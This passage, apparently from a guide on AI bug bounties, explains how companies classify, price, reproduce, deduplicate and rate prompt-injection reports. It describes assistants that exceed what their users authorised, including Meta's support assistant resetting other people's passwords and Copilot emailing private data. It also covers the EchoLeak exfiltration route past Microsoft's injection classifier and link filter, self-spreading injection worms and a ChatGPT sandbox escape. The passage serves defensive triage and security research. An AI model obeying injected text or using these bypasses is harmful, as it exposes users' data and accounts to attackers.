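Later work has moved closer to real products. *AgentWorm* (2026) criticises Morris II for relying on a simplified email assistant and for spreading only one step before the poisoned text drops out of the retrieved material. Its attack targets OpenClaw, a widely used system for running agents, and exploits how the real software works. Another demonstration, AgentHopper, spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. *Invitation Is All You Need!* outlines a worm that would steal a victim's contacts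 through the Gemini assistant's browser and email them the same injection, but presents it as an extension of the email theft that the researchers had demonstrated.

A self-spreading injection can move between users without breaking the isolation boundary. Alice's assistant is allowed to send email on her behalf, and Carol's is allowed to read what Alice sends, so each step is a single-user attack that uses permissions the victim granted. But one injection can reach people the attacker has never contacted. It makes sense to classify such an injection as single-user, because the company must fix how agents store and forward text, and to record its ability to spread as a reason for urgency.

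### Meta AI's guessable identifiers

In December 2024 Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security company AppSecure, was studying how Meta's AI chatbot let people edit a prompt to get a new answer. He examined the traffic between his browser and Meta and found that Meta's servers gave each prompt and its response a unique number. When he changed the number in a request, the server sent back another person's prompt and the AI's response (Çıtak, 2025, *Meta paid a $10,000 bounty for a major AI privacy flaw*).

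The numbers were easy to guess, according to TechRadar's *Meta patches worrying security bug which could have exposed user AI prompts*, and the server never checked whether the person asking had a right to the record. The missing check matters more. Longer, random numbers would have made other people's prompts harder to find, but anyone who obtained a valid number could still have read the record.

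Hodkasia reported the flaw on 26 December 2024. Meta fixed it on 24 January 2025, paid him $10,000 and found no evidence that anyone had abused it.

The flaw exposed conversations with an AI system but did not involve the model. An attacker needed only an ordinary account, and victims could do nothing to avoid it. An attacker could have used a program to try one number after another and collect many people's prompts, whereas an injection would have had to work on each victim's assistant separately. For triage, this is a conventional access flaw that an engineer can reproduce every time with two test accounts.

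### The Instagram takeovers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending an AI support assistant, which could reset passwords, to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. By the end of May, attackers were using it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. Their targets included the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*. Attackers also stole short usernames, which can sell for six-figure sums.

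*Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot* (Schneier, 2026) describes a video in which someone opens a chat with the assistant and asks it to add a new email address to the target's account. The assistant sends a verification code to that address. The attacker types the code into the chat, and the assistant offers a button to reset the password. The code proves only that the attacker can read their own email, and nothing in the exchange establishes who owns the account. The attackers made their requests directly in the chat and did not hide any instructions in a web page or email.

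Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the attack to an ordinary software bug. It says the support tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but because of a bug in a separate code path, the system failed to check the address against the one on the account. Aiden Sinnott, a threat researcher at the security company Sophos, instead called the attack a form of prompt injection, according to bzh.life, which relays a report in *The Guardian*.

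This was a cross-user attack whether Meta or Sinnott is right, because one person's chat changed another person's account. If Meta is right, the attackers didn't need to override the assistant's instructions, and an ordinary web form with the same missing check would have been just as vulnerable. If Sinnott is right, the attackers manipulated an assistant that had power over accounts its user didn't own. The main remedy is also the same, since a check outside the model would have blocked the reset whatever the assistant's output.

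Meta discovered the attacks on 31 May. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April, more than six weeks earlier, and put the number of people affected at 20,225. Attackers probably entered fewer accounts than that, because some of the people who reset their passwords through the tool may have been the real owners, as SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* points out. Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication (an extra login step such as a code from the owner's phone), so the total leaves out anyone whose password the attackers reset but whose account they couldn't enter.

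The Decoder's early report, *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, said the attack bypassed two-factor authentication, but Meta said in its letter that attackers could log in only where the owner had not turned it on. Meta's version is probably more accurate, because the company can see its own login records and the early reports relied heavily on what hackers posted, but outsiders can't verify it.

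Meta says that, on the day it identified the attacks, it disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links the faulty path had generated. It also made the owners of affected accounts reset their passwords.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker only had to send an employee an email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, call it a "zero-click" attack because the victim didn't have to follow a link or open an attachment. But the victim did have to use Copilot, for example by asking it about a project, and Copilot had to retrieve the attacker's email while preparing the answer.

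The attack got past several safeguards. Microsoft's classifier for detecting injections in incoming content let the email through because it read like a normal business request to its human recipient. Copilot followed the email's instructions and put sensitive details from the user's files or messages into the web address of an image. A filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers missed a less common way of writing them. The user's software then automatically tried to load the image, which would send the details to the attacker as part of the address.

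A browser policy that blocked images from unapproved sites should also have stopped this. But the approved list included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request, and the attack sent the data through it.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May and found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection being weaponised to steal data from a real product. But Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the technique an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

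Reddy and Gujral also describe EchoLeak as a complete failure of Copilot's isolation mechanisms, by which they mean the separation between an outsider's email and the organisation's private data. Copilot could read only what the victim could read, so the separation between employees' accounts held. EchoLeak was therefore a single-user attack, but Microsoft still rated it critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. An executive's permissions may cover much of a company's confidential material, and an attacker could send the same email to every address in the company.

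### Reach is not the number of victims

A triager can't classify a report by who typed the text, because the Instagram attackers typed into their own chats and harmed other people. The label also doesn't show how many people an attack will harm. If 100,000 agents read a popular page containing an injection that works 2% of the time, it would harm 2,000 people, one at a time, while a cross-user flaw in a feature that only 50 people are testing could expose at most those 50.

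Companies have a reason to keep the distinction rather than just estimate the number of victims, because the estimate is much less certain than the classification. A researcher can show with two test accounts that a server returns the wrong person's data. The number of victims of a malicious page depends on how many people visit it, how many of them use an agent on it, and how quickly someone takes it down, and nobody can establish these in advance.

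The distinction also helps the company respond. If a flaw lets an attack reach other users, the company can repair the shared component and search its logs for requests that crossed between accounts. After an attack on a single user, the logs may show only that an agent read a page and sent a message, both of which the user allowed. The company then has to find the malicious content, and it may need to change what the agent can do without asking.

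Victims also differ in their ability to protect themselves. Someone worried about a malicious page can avoid using an agent on unfamiliar sites or refuse a suspicious permission request. The people whose prompts Hodkasia could read had no such option. The Instagram victims' only defence was two-factor authentication, which had nothing to do with how they used the assistant.

Some attacks combine both kinds. An injection on a web page might take over a victim's agent and then use a second flaw to escape from the agent's virtual machine. If the researcher has demonstrated only the takeover, the report describes a single-user attack, even if an escape seems plausible. If the escape works from the researcher's own agent, the company has a cross-user flaw whether or not the injection works.

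### Classifying a report

A triager can classify most reports by working through these questions in order:

1. **Did the attack reach anything outside the permissions of the user whose agent or account it used?** If so, it is a cross-user attack, even if the researcher typed every word into their own chat. The next task is to find the shared component that failed.
2. **Does the agent itself have power over other people's accounts?** If the attack misused that power, treat it as cross-user as well. Check whether ordinary code outside the model confirms that the person asking owns the account.
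3. **Could someone else deliver the text to a victim's agent?** If the only way to make the attack work is for people to type it into their own chats, and it harms nobody else, it is self-injection. If an attacker could deliver it by email or on a web page, it is a single-user attack.
4. **How would a single-user attack find its victims?** Record whether the attacker has to choose a target or can publish the lure, and what each victim has to do. Also record whether the text survives in memory or copies itself into messages.
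5. **How many people could it plausibly harm, and how badly?** Keep this estimate separate from the classification, so that the company can revise it without reopening the question of which boundary failed.

If the report lacks the evidence to answer the first question, the triager should ask the researcher to repeat the test with a second account they own. If the attack reaches the second account's data without that account's agent having read anything from the attacker, a boundary has failed.

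## Setting the payouts

An injection that meets the scope rules can earn from a few hundred dollars to tens of thousands. Companies usually set a base award based on the flaw's severity, then apply multipliers that raise or lower it for factors such as the quality of the report.

### What a price has to do

Awards have to be high enough to attract skilled researchers, who can choose between programmes. A researcher who spends 60 hours on an injection against an email agent and wants to earn $100 an hour needs an award of $6,000 if the company is certain to pay. But if one report in three is a duplicate, a typical rate for bug bounties, the award has to be $9,000 for the researcher to earn the same on average. That is already more than the $7,500 maximum in OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, and it doesn't include the time spent on ideas that never became a working attack.

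Researchers can also learn from the payouts which harms matter most to the company. They seem to respond to this, since Google received more high-value reports after it raised its top rewards in 2024. Payouts that don't match the severity of the harm would therefore lead researchers to look for the wrong flaws. If a company paid as much for a misleading summary of a holiday flat as for the theft of a user's emails, it would mostly get reports of misleading summaries, because they are easier to produce.

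The third job is to discourage low-effort reports, since staff have to read even the worthless ones. In January 2026 the open-source project curl ended its bounty after a surge of unreliable reports, some written with AI, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. Raising payouts can make this worse, because a large award also attracts people who send in anything that might win. Companies try to avoid this by paying nothing for minor flaws and more for good evidence. Microsoft pays $0 for low-severity flaws in its consumer Copilot. OpenAI will pay for bug fixes but not for "requests for general product improvements", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

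Mozilla-backed 0DIN can be less strict. It pays $500 for a single prompt that produces unsafe output, according to 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*. It turns the reports it validates into tests and detection tools for its customers, so even a minor finding can be useful. A company that only wants to repair its own assistant gets much less from the same report.

### What raises or lowers an award

The type of harm usually sets the base award. Google's AI programme pays up to $20,000 for a rogue action, such as unlocking a victim's door, up to $15,000 for data exfiltration and up to $5,000 for lesser classes of attack. Other companies also pay more for control than for access to information, but the gap varies. Microsoft offers up to $30,000 for code injection and $12,000 for information disclosure. Meta's rules for mobile apps, *Mobile remote code execution*, set a maximum of $300,000 for running code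 on a victim's phone and $20,000 for reading sensitive data from the app's memory. These gaps are probably large because an attacker who can run code can often read the data too. A rogue action doesn't always expose data, since an injection that unlocks a door may reveal nothing about the owner.

Payouts are higher still if an attack crosses from one user's account to another's. 0DIN pays $5,000 for exfiltrating sensitive context, and $15,000 if the data crosses between tenants, the separate customers who share a system. Its $5,000 tier also covers a multi-step prompt injection with a real-world consequence.

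Companies also pay more for flaws in their important products, partly because more people use them. Under its mobile rules, Meta pays the full amount for flaws in Facebook, Messenger, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp, and at most half that for flaws in its other apps. Google's main bounty program similarly ranks applications by priority. Product importance is a rough substitute for the number of people exposed, which is much harder to estimate for each report.

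An attack that needs less help from the victim is worth more. Meta counts the actions a victim has to take, which it calls clicks, and publishes these multipliers for flaws that let an attacker run code in its mobile apps:

| What the victim has to do | Multiplier | Award from a $300,000 maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (0-click) | 1 | $300,000 |
| One action, such as answering a call (1-click) | 0.75 | $225,000 |
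| Two or more actions | 0.5 | $150,000 |

The multipliers combine. In Meta's example, a researcher shows that a crash in one of the company's less important apps could let an attacker run code after one click by the victim. The maximum for an exploitable crash is $120,000, so the award is up to $120,000 × 0.75 × 0.5 = $45,000.

Clicks are harder to count for an agent. In the EchoLeak attack, the victim followed no link but did have to ask Copilot a question. A company could reasonably ignore anything victims would have done anyway, such as asking for a summary of their email, and count only the extra steps an attacker has to talk them into, such as approving an unusual permission request.

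Microsoft's payouts depend heavily on report quality. A critical code injection earns $30,000 with a high-quality report, $20,000 with a medium-quality one and $10,000 with a low-quality one. A low-quality report of a critical flaw can therefore earn less than a high-quality report of a flaw one grade lower, which earns up to $20,000. OpenAI's bonus for quality is only 15%. It values a reliable demonstration because this helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

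Novelty mostly determines whether a researcher gets paid at all, but Google also pays more for it. Its multipliers for quality and novelty can raise a $20,000 award to $30,000. This bonus makes sense for prompt injection because the company may learn far more from the first example of a new technique than from another rewording of an old one.

### Published awards

Most of these figures are maximums, so they show how a company ranks flaws better than they show what researchers usually earn.

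| Programme | Date of prices | Published awards | Main adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI programme | October 2025 | Up to $20,000 for rogue actions, $15,000 for data exfiltration and $5,000 for lesser classes | Up to $30,000 with multipliers |
| Microsoft, consumer Copilot | Table last changed September 2025 | $250 to $30,000; up to $8,000 in the two AI-specific categories | Severity and report quality |
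| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Up to $7,500 | OpenAI's discretion |
| OpenAI, Security Bug Bounty | November 2026 | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products; up to $100,000 for exceptional ones | Priority, report quality and loyalty |
| 0DIN | Undated | $500, $2,500, $5,000 or $15,000 | Impact, reproducibility and how many systems are affected |

Microsoft's AI-specific categories are "inference manipulation" and "inferential information disclosure". A prompt injection probably belongs in the first, where Microsoft pays $2,000 to $8,000 for the most severe flaws, depending on report quality. If a report qualifies for several awards, Microsoft pays the highest. A researcher whose injection leaks a victim's email may therefore earn more if Microsoft also accepts it as ordinary information disclosure, which pays up to $12,000.

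0DIN's tiers don't fully match its other prices. The $2,500 tier includes system prompt extraction, but 0DIN has also listed a $100 reward for the same thing. The tiers are probably a general guide, and a researcher would need to check the detailed scope before relying on them.

OpenAI's $7,500 reward is for reports of high-severity problems that researchers can reproduce consistently, and the reports must include clear recommendations for fixing them, according to SecurityWeek. OpenAI decides the actual amount.

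### OpenAI's formula of November 2026

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced higher awards for its Security Bug Bounty, which covers conventional flaws. The midpoints of the award ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI kept the maximum base award for exceptional flaws at $100,000. Its *Security on the path to AGI* had announced the increase to that level, from $20,000, in March 2025.

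Researchers can now earn three bonuses on top of the base award. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives a multiplier of 1.30 for priority, meaning a flaw in a recent feature, and 1.15 for a high-quality report. The third bonus rewards loyalty to the programme and has five tiers. Punto Informatico doesn't give its multiplier, but does give a total of $171,925 for a researcher in the top tier who reports an exceptional flaw. The loyalty multiplier follows from the other numbers:

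$171,925 ÷ ($100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15) = 1.15

The whole calculation is then:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

OpenAI's example is a hypothetical flaw that exposes other people's conversations, according to volny.centrum.cz's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026). In a second example, an attacker takes over a ChatGPT account after one click by its owner. This is a critical flaw, and the same multipliers give:

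$30,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $51,577.50

OpenAI gives this as $51,577, up from $6,500 under the old rules. Both examples only illustrate the calculation, and neither is a prompt injection.

The award in the second example rose nearly eightfold, but only part of the increase is available to everyone. The base award rose by a factor of 4.6, and the bonuses multiply it by another 1.72. A newcomer who sends an excellent report about an older feature would get up to $34,500, assuming the lowest loyalty tier adds nothing. For exceptional flaws, the entire increase comes from the bonuses.

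The loyalty bonus is unusual because it depends on who reports the flaw, so two researchers could earn different amounts for identical reports. OpenAI may still benefit, since experienced participants know the rules and are less likely to waste a triager's time. But the bonus makes the programme less attractive to skilled people who haven't tried it.

The priority bonus encourages researchers to look at new features early, when fewer people have tested them. OpenAI also plans short campaigns with separate bonus money for newly launched features.

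Raising payouts can also give researchers a reason to delay, since anyone who expected the November increase could have earned more by holding back a report until then. OpenAI reduced this incentive by applying the new ranges to reports it had received but not yet paid for. It also promised to top up awards from the previous 30 days if the researcher would have received more under the new ranges.

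The reports of the increase describe only the Security Bug Bounty, so the maximum award in the Safety Bug Bounty, which covers hijacked agents, is apparently still $7,500. Before November, that was slightly more than the $6,500 award in OpenAI's example of an account takeover. It is now a quarter of the base award for the same takeover.

This gives researchers a stronger reason to dispute how their reports are classified and to look for a second flaw that would move a report to the Security Bug Bounty.

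### Three payments for private chats

The maximums can be compared with what companies actually paid for three reports about strangers reading people's conversations with an AI system.

In October 2026 the security company Parameter found that a shared ChatGPT link could expose the private chats of anyone who opened it. Infobae's *Un fallo de ChatGPT permitía acceder a conversaciones privadas* (2026) reports that Parameter created a shared conversation containing a web page preview and an interactive mathematical graph. ChatGPT runs such previews in a sandbox, a sealed area that can't reach the rest of the page. But the graph loaded an on-screen keyboard outside the sandbox, and the keyboard accepted messages without properly checking who had sent them. The preview could use the keyboard to run code in the visitor's ChatGPT session, read chats the visitor had never shared and act through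 the visitor's account.

In the first version of the attack, the victim had to open the link and then press a preview button. A parameter later made the preview start automatically, so opening the link was enough. Meta's click multipliers don't cover this product, but under them the change would have raised the award from 50% to 75% of the maximum.

Parameter reported the flaw on 18 October. OpenAI reproduced it, raised its priority from P2 to P1 three days later and blocked the attack on the web by 26 October. It paid $5,000. Simon Willison thought this could be low given what an attacker might have done. Punto Informatico called OpenAI's old awards rather low compared with its competitors'.

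Parameter may receive more. Since it reported the flaw 15 days before the announcement, the $5,000 award should fall within the 30-day period. The attack closely resembles OpenAI's example of a one-click account takeover, for which the base award is now up to $30,000. If OpenAI classifies it that way, Parameter could receive up to $25,000 more, before any loyalty bonus.

Malwarebytes' *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations* (2025) also reported that Meta paid Sandeep Hodkasia $10,000 for a flaw. That flaw had greater reach than Parameter's attack because it didn't depend on each victim opening a link, but Parameter's attack could also take actions in the account. The two awards come from different companies, so they can't show how much either company values reach.

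The third payment, described in *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), was $2,000 from OpenAI for a report that a prompt injection had made ChatGPT reveal other users' personal and health information. Bugcrowd lists the report as P1 and resolved. A confirmed leak of this kind would be very serious, and $2,000 would be a low payment for it. But Uzonyi's account discusses how hard it is to tell a real leak from a hallucination, in which the model makes up plausible personal details. Doubt about what the attack exposed might explain why this P1 report earned less than half as much as Parameter's, though OpenAI's reasons aren't public.

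### Awards and expected harm

One way to check a price list is to estimate the harm an attacker could do with each flaw:

expected harm = people exposed × success rate × harm per victim

The table applies the formula to three flaws in a hypothetical email agent with a million users. It also gives the maximum base award each flaw might earn under OpenAI's current rules.

| Invented flaw | People exposed | Success rate | Harm per victim | Expected harm | Maximum base award |
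|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious email to one chosen executive | 1 | 50% | $100,000 | $50,000 | $7,500 |
| Injection on a popular web page | 50,000 | 4% | $200 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Missing access check that exposes any user's chats | 1,000,000 | 100% | $50 | $50,000,000 | $100,000 |

The web page attack earns nothing because OpenAI pays for agent hijacks only if they work at least 50% of the time. It would still harm 2,000 people, and its expected harm is eight times that of the email. A minimum success rate makes reports easier to check, but it can exclude an attack that has a low success rate and reaches many people.

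The missing access check does 1,000 times as much expected harm as the email, but the award is only about 13 times as high. Real price lists show a similar pattern, with awards that roughly double or triple for attacks that cross between accounts, even though such attacks might have thousands of times as many victims. 0DIN's top tier, which includes exfiltration between tenants, pays three times as much as the tier below. OpenAI's base award in its example of exposed conversations is about 3.3 times its base award for taking over one account. In the programme for Meta's Muse agent, the overall maximum is 2.3 times the limit for attacks on one user.

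The best reason for this is that an award pays for a researcher's work, which doesn't grow with the number of victims. Finding a missing access check takes about as long in a product with a million users as in one with a thousand. The company needs to pay enough to make the search worthwhile, but paying more may bring in few extra reports.

The estimates are also too uncertain to base payouts on. If the company noticed the missing access check after an attacker had copied 10,000 people's chats, the harm would be $500,000 instead of $50 million, and not much greater than the harm from the web page. A report's value also depends on whether an attacker would have found the flaw before the company fixed it. If that chance was 1%, the report on the access check prevented an expected $500,000 of harm, even assuming the attacker would have reached every user.

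Paying by the number of victims could also encourage researchers to delay their reports. Someone who found a flaw in a feature with 50 testers would earn far more by reporting it after the public launch, when the flaw could do real damage. OpenAI's bonus for new features encourages them to report early.

An attacker's income can grow with each victim or depend on one very valuable account. A bounty can't always match what an attacker could earn, such as the price of a stolen Instagram username. It doesn't need to match that to attract researchers who wouldn't commit a crime, but it does have to compete with their other legal work.

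### Do companies underpay for injections?

Critics can point to large gaps between payouts at the same company. Microsoft pays at most $8,000 for inference manipulation, which is about a quarter of its maximum for code injection and the same as its maximum for cross-site scripting, an old type of web flaw. OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for hijacking an agent, although hijacking one with access to a mailbox may let an attacker do as much harm as taking over a chat account.

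OpenAI also pays more for some attacks that have no direct victim. In July 2026 it doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak on biological risks to $50,000, in a private programme that also offers smaller sums for partial success (OpenAI, 2026). The new reward is nearly seven times the maximum for a hijacked agent. There is a reasonable case for paying more, because a biological weapon could do enormous harm and the company is looking for a few very difficult attacks.

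The companies have three main arguments for paying less for injections. One is that they get less for their money, because a fix for one injection may leave many rewordings that still work. This is a good reason to pay little for reports that only show the model following the wrong text. It is a weaker reason for OpenAI's low maximum, because the Safety Bug Bounty already requires reports to describe problems that the company can address through clear steps. A report that meets this condition shouldn't earn less because injections in general are hard to fix.

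The right payout also depends on how hard it is to produce a working injection. If researchers can do it in an afternoon, a company doesn't need to offer much, and a high payout would bring in many similar reports. The payout needs to rise as agents become harder to attack. If experienced researchers stop sending reports while the company's own testers still find serious injections, the payout is probably too low to attract enough skilled work.

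The companies can also argue that most injections harm one user at a time. That justifies paying less than for a flaw that opens everyone's account, but not less than for a conventional attack that affects as many people. OpenAI's base award for a one-click account takeover, which also affects one account at a time, is four times its maximum for a hijacked agent.

The complaint is therefore fairly convincing for OpenAI since November, and probably for Microsoft if it prices most injections as inference manipulation. It is weaker for Google, which offers its highest AI award for rogue actions, and for Meta, which pays up to $130,000 for injections that affect a single Muse user. Those awards show that a company can pay well for some injections without paying for every rewording. OpenAI could close the gap most simply by setting the base award according to what the attacker achieved, so that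 taking over someone's account earned the same through an injection as through a conventional flaw.

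## Checking reports for reproducibility, duplicates and severity

A triager at a company that makes an email assistant receives a report of the mailbox attack, in which hidden instructions in an email make the assistant send a summary of the whole mailbox to a stranger. This kind of harm is in scope, but the triager still has to find out whether the attack works, whether the company already knows about it, how severe it is and which team should fix it.

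### Reproducing the attack

A triager may send the same email between two test accounts, ask the assistant the same question, and find that it ignores the hidden text. The report may still be valid, because an injection may just need more tries. Staff at Google sometimes couldn't reproduce an AI report even when it was well written and came with a clear video. A video shows only that an attack worked once, perhaps after many failures.

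The number of tries a triager needs to reproduce an attack depends on its success rate, the share of attempts in which it works. Ten tries will almost certainly reveal an attack that works half the time. If the attack works once in a hundred tries, the triager has only a 10% chance of seeing it work in ten tries and would need about 300 for a 95% chance. Nobody can run that many by hand for every report, and the triager can't tell in advance which reports warrant it.

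### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI limits this work by accepting agent hijacks in its Safety Bug Bounty only if they are "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The announcement doesn't set a number of attempts. The table shows the results for ten attempts, assuming that they are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| True success rate | Chance of at least one success in ten | Chance of at least five in ten | Expected victims if 1,000 users each meet the attack once |
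|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | Under 0.1% | 10 |
| 10% | 65% | 0.2% | 100 |
| 40% | 99% | 37% | 400 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 62% | 500 |
| 70% | Over 99.9% | 95% | 700 |

Ten attempts give only a rough test of whether an attack meets the rule's 50% threshold. An attack that works exactly half the time should qualify but fails 38% of these tests, while one that works 40% of the time passes 37% of them. With 100 attempts per test, the 40% attack would pass only about 3% of the time, but an attack right at the threshold would still fail almost half the time.

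Researchers can also choose which results to submit. Someone whose attack works 40% of the time and who runs three sets of ten attempts has about a 75% chance of getting at least one set that passes. The triager should ask for a count of all attempts, including failures, and run a fresh set before deciding.

The rule's main benefit is that engineers need few tests to investigate a reliable attack. Suppose they change the assistant and the attack then fails ten times in a row. If the attack used to work half the time, ten straight failures would happen by luck only about 0.1% of the time, so the change almost certainly had an effect. If it used to work 10% of the time, ten straight failures would happen 35% of the time even if the change did nothing.

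But the rule excludes unreliable attacks that could still do a lot of damage, like the 10% attack in the table. An attacker who can send thousands of emails for almost nothing has little need for a reliable injection. The attacker can also email the same person repeatedly. If the attempts are independent, seven emails that each have a 10% chance of working give a 52% chance that at least one works. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say whether a researcher could submit such a series as a single attack.

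A company could keep most of the benefit of a minimum success rate while lowering it for attacks that cause severe harm, provided the researcher supplies more evidence. For an attack that steals the contents of a mailbox, for example, the company could run 100 attempts automatically and require ten successes.

### Changing models and what to record

The assistant may have changed since the researcher tested it. According to Google, even closely related models can respond differently to the same request. If all the triager's attempts to reproduce the attack fail, the company may have fixed the flaw by accident, or the triager may be using a different version of the model.

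In its bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026, Microsoft accepted only flaws that researchers could reproduce on the latest, fully patched version. This rule makes sense for software that customers install, because it stops the company paying for flaws it has already fixed. It can be unfair to researchers who report attacks on an online assistant, since the company may update the model before it tests the report. The attack may also start working again after a later update, so a triager who can't reproduce a severe attack should keep the report and retest it when the model changes.

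HackerOne's guide to AI bounties advises companies to freeze non-critical updates while researchers are testing, and to announce any emergency patch with its time and version. This could work for a campaign of a few weeks, but a company can hardly freeze updates to a consumer product for a bounty that never closes.

Good records help reviewers reproduce a reported flaw. Microsoft asked participants to include the conversation ID, which they could get by typing a command in the chat, and to describe how they expected the system to behave. Google said in 2024 that it was looking for ways to collect the information needed to reproduce a flaw while protecting users' privacy.

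For the mailbox attack, a useful report would record:

- the product, the model version if the researcher can see it, the conversation ID and the time of each attempt
- the assistant's settings, including its connected tools, its permissions and anything stored in its memory
- the complete email, and everything the test user typed or approved
- the number of attempts and successes
- what data left the account, and where it went.

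The assistant's settings matter because an attack may work only if the assistant can send mail without asking first. The full sequence of messages also matters because some attacks work only after several exchanges. A report can include these details and still be short. GitHub, which hosts software projects, asks for a short summary, clear steps with evidence, and a statement of what an attacker could achieve. It says that long theoretical sections and AI-written filler slow down triage by making the finding harder to spot.

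### Deciding whether a report is a duplicate

The mailbox attack finally works in seven of ten attempts. The triager then searches for earlier reports of the same flaw, because a duplicate usually earns nothing.

With a conventional flaw, two reports are usually duplicates if the same change to the code fixes both. This is harder to apply to an injection because many wordings can exploit one weakness. Suppose the company has four reports about its email assistant:

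| Report | Technique in the hidden text | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| A | Claims that the user's task is already finished | Emailed private data to a stranger without asking |
| B | Makes the same claim in other words | Emailed private data to a stranger without asking |
| C | Imitates a message from one of the assistant's tools | Emailed private data to a stranger without asking |
| D | Claims that the user's task is already finished | Opened a web address containing private data |

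If the company counts by wording, all four reports are new. If it counts by technique, A, B and D are one finding and C is another. If it counts by failed safeguard, A, B and C are one finding, because a confirmation step before sending mail would have stopped all three. D is separate because stopping it requires a control on the addresses the assistant can open.

**Wording** is the easiest thing to compare but the least useful. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

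The researchers then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three attacks that were not used in their training. The worst result for the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection was an attack that succeeded in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. The team thinks this is at least partly because attack tools reuse a trick once it works. Both tools were supposed to produce varied attacks, but they measured variety by wording, and RL-Hammer could meet its target by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

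The final test was small, and the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them, but the larger collection gave the worse defence in three of their four setups. A bounty that paid for every new wording could have the same problem, because the company could receive thousands of reports and learn very little from them.

**Technique** is a better guide to what the model gets wrong. If the company already knows that its model believes false claims about finished tasks, report C is valuable because it reveals another weakness. But someone has to decide which attacks share a technique. A hidden message that imitates a calendar tool and one that imitates a search tool might count as one technique or two.

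**Failed safeguard** is the criterion closest to the test for conventional flaws because it depends on what engineers would change. But a company can describe the safeguard too broadly. If it is always "the model should ignore instructions in content", every injection after the first is a duplicate, and the company never has to pay again.

A reasonable policy is to identify duplicates by the safeguard that failed when a change to ordinary software would stop the attack, and by the technique when only the model failed. Under this policy, A and B are duplicates and D is new. C is a duplicate for payment, but the triager should still pass its technique to the team that trains the model, and a small bonus would encourage researchers to keep sending such reports. For safety problems such as forbidden images, HackerOne suggests instead defining each bad result in advance as a "flag" with a fixed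 price, because researchers can reach the same result in many ways.

Microsoft's exclusion of patterns it is already working to mitigate can rule out more reports than any of these methods, because it can apply to attacks nobody has submitted before. The exclusion makes sense while engineers are building a fix, because paying for 50 more examples wouldn't make them finish sooner.

But the exclusion has no published time limit, and Microsoft alone decides when it applies. If a mitigation takes a year, researchers have little reason to report attacks of that kind in the meantime, including any that the mitigation won't stop. Microsoft reduces this problem by reviewing every submission individually and considering out-of-scope reports under its standard award policy. It could also tell each rejected researcher when it opened the internal investigation, and agree to reconsider the report if the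 attack still works after the fix.

Publishing the full list of known patterns would be fairer to researchers but would also show attackers which weaknesses remain open. Automated duplicate checks have the same problem. Ng (2026) reports in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* that Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, has introduced a tool that can flag duplicates before a researcher submits a report. An attacker who could query a tool like this freely might learn which attacks a company hasn't fixed.

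### Rating severity

The mailbox attack turns out to be new, so the triager rates its severity. Microsoft (2023) published a severity classification for AI flaws to give outside researchers and its own engineers a common way to discuss impact. The main ratings that apply to an assistant are:

| What the attacker can do | What the victim must do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Use an injection to steal another user's data or take privileged actions for that user | Nothing (zero-click) | Critical |
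| The same | One or more clicks | Important |
| Use an injection only to change the model's output | Not specified | Content issue, which Microsoft assesses separately |
| Make the model reveal another user's confidential input | Not specified | Important |
| Make the model reveal its system prompt | Not specified | Not in scope |

Microsoft also rates poisoning a model's training data as Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users or produces content they see, but Low if only the attacker is affected. It rates copying a confidential model closely enough to reproduce how it works as Critical. When an attacker uses a model's answers to infer private information, the rating depends on how sensitive the information is, and the flaw counts only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident that the inference is right.

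The mailbox attack would probably be rated Critical because its victim only has to use the assistant normally, as in EchoLeak, which Microsoft rated Critical. If the victim had to approve the outgoing message, the rating would fall to Important. In the Microsoft 365 bounty, that would have cut the maximum award for inference manipulation from $8,000 to $4,000.

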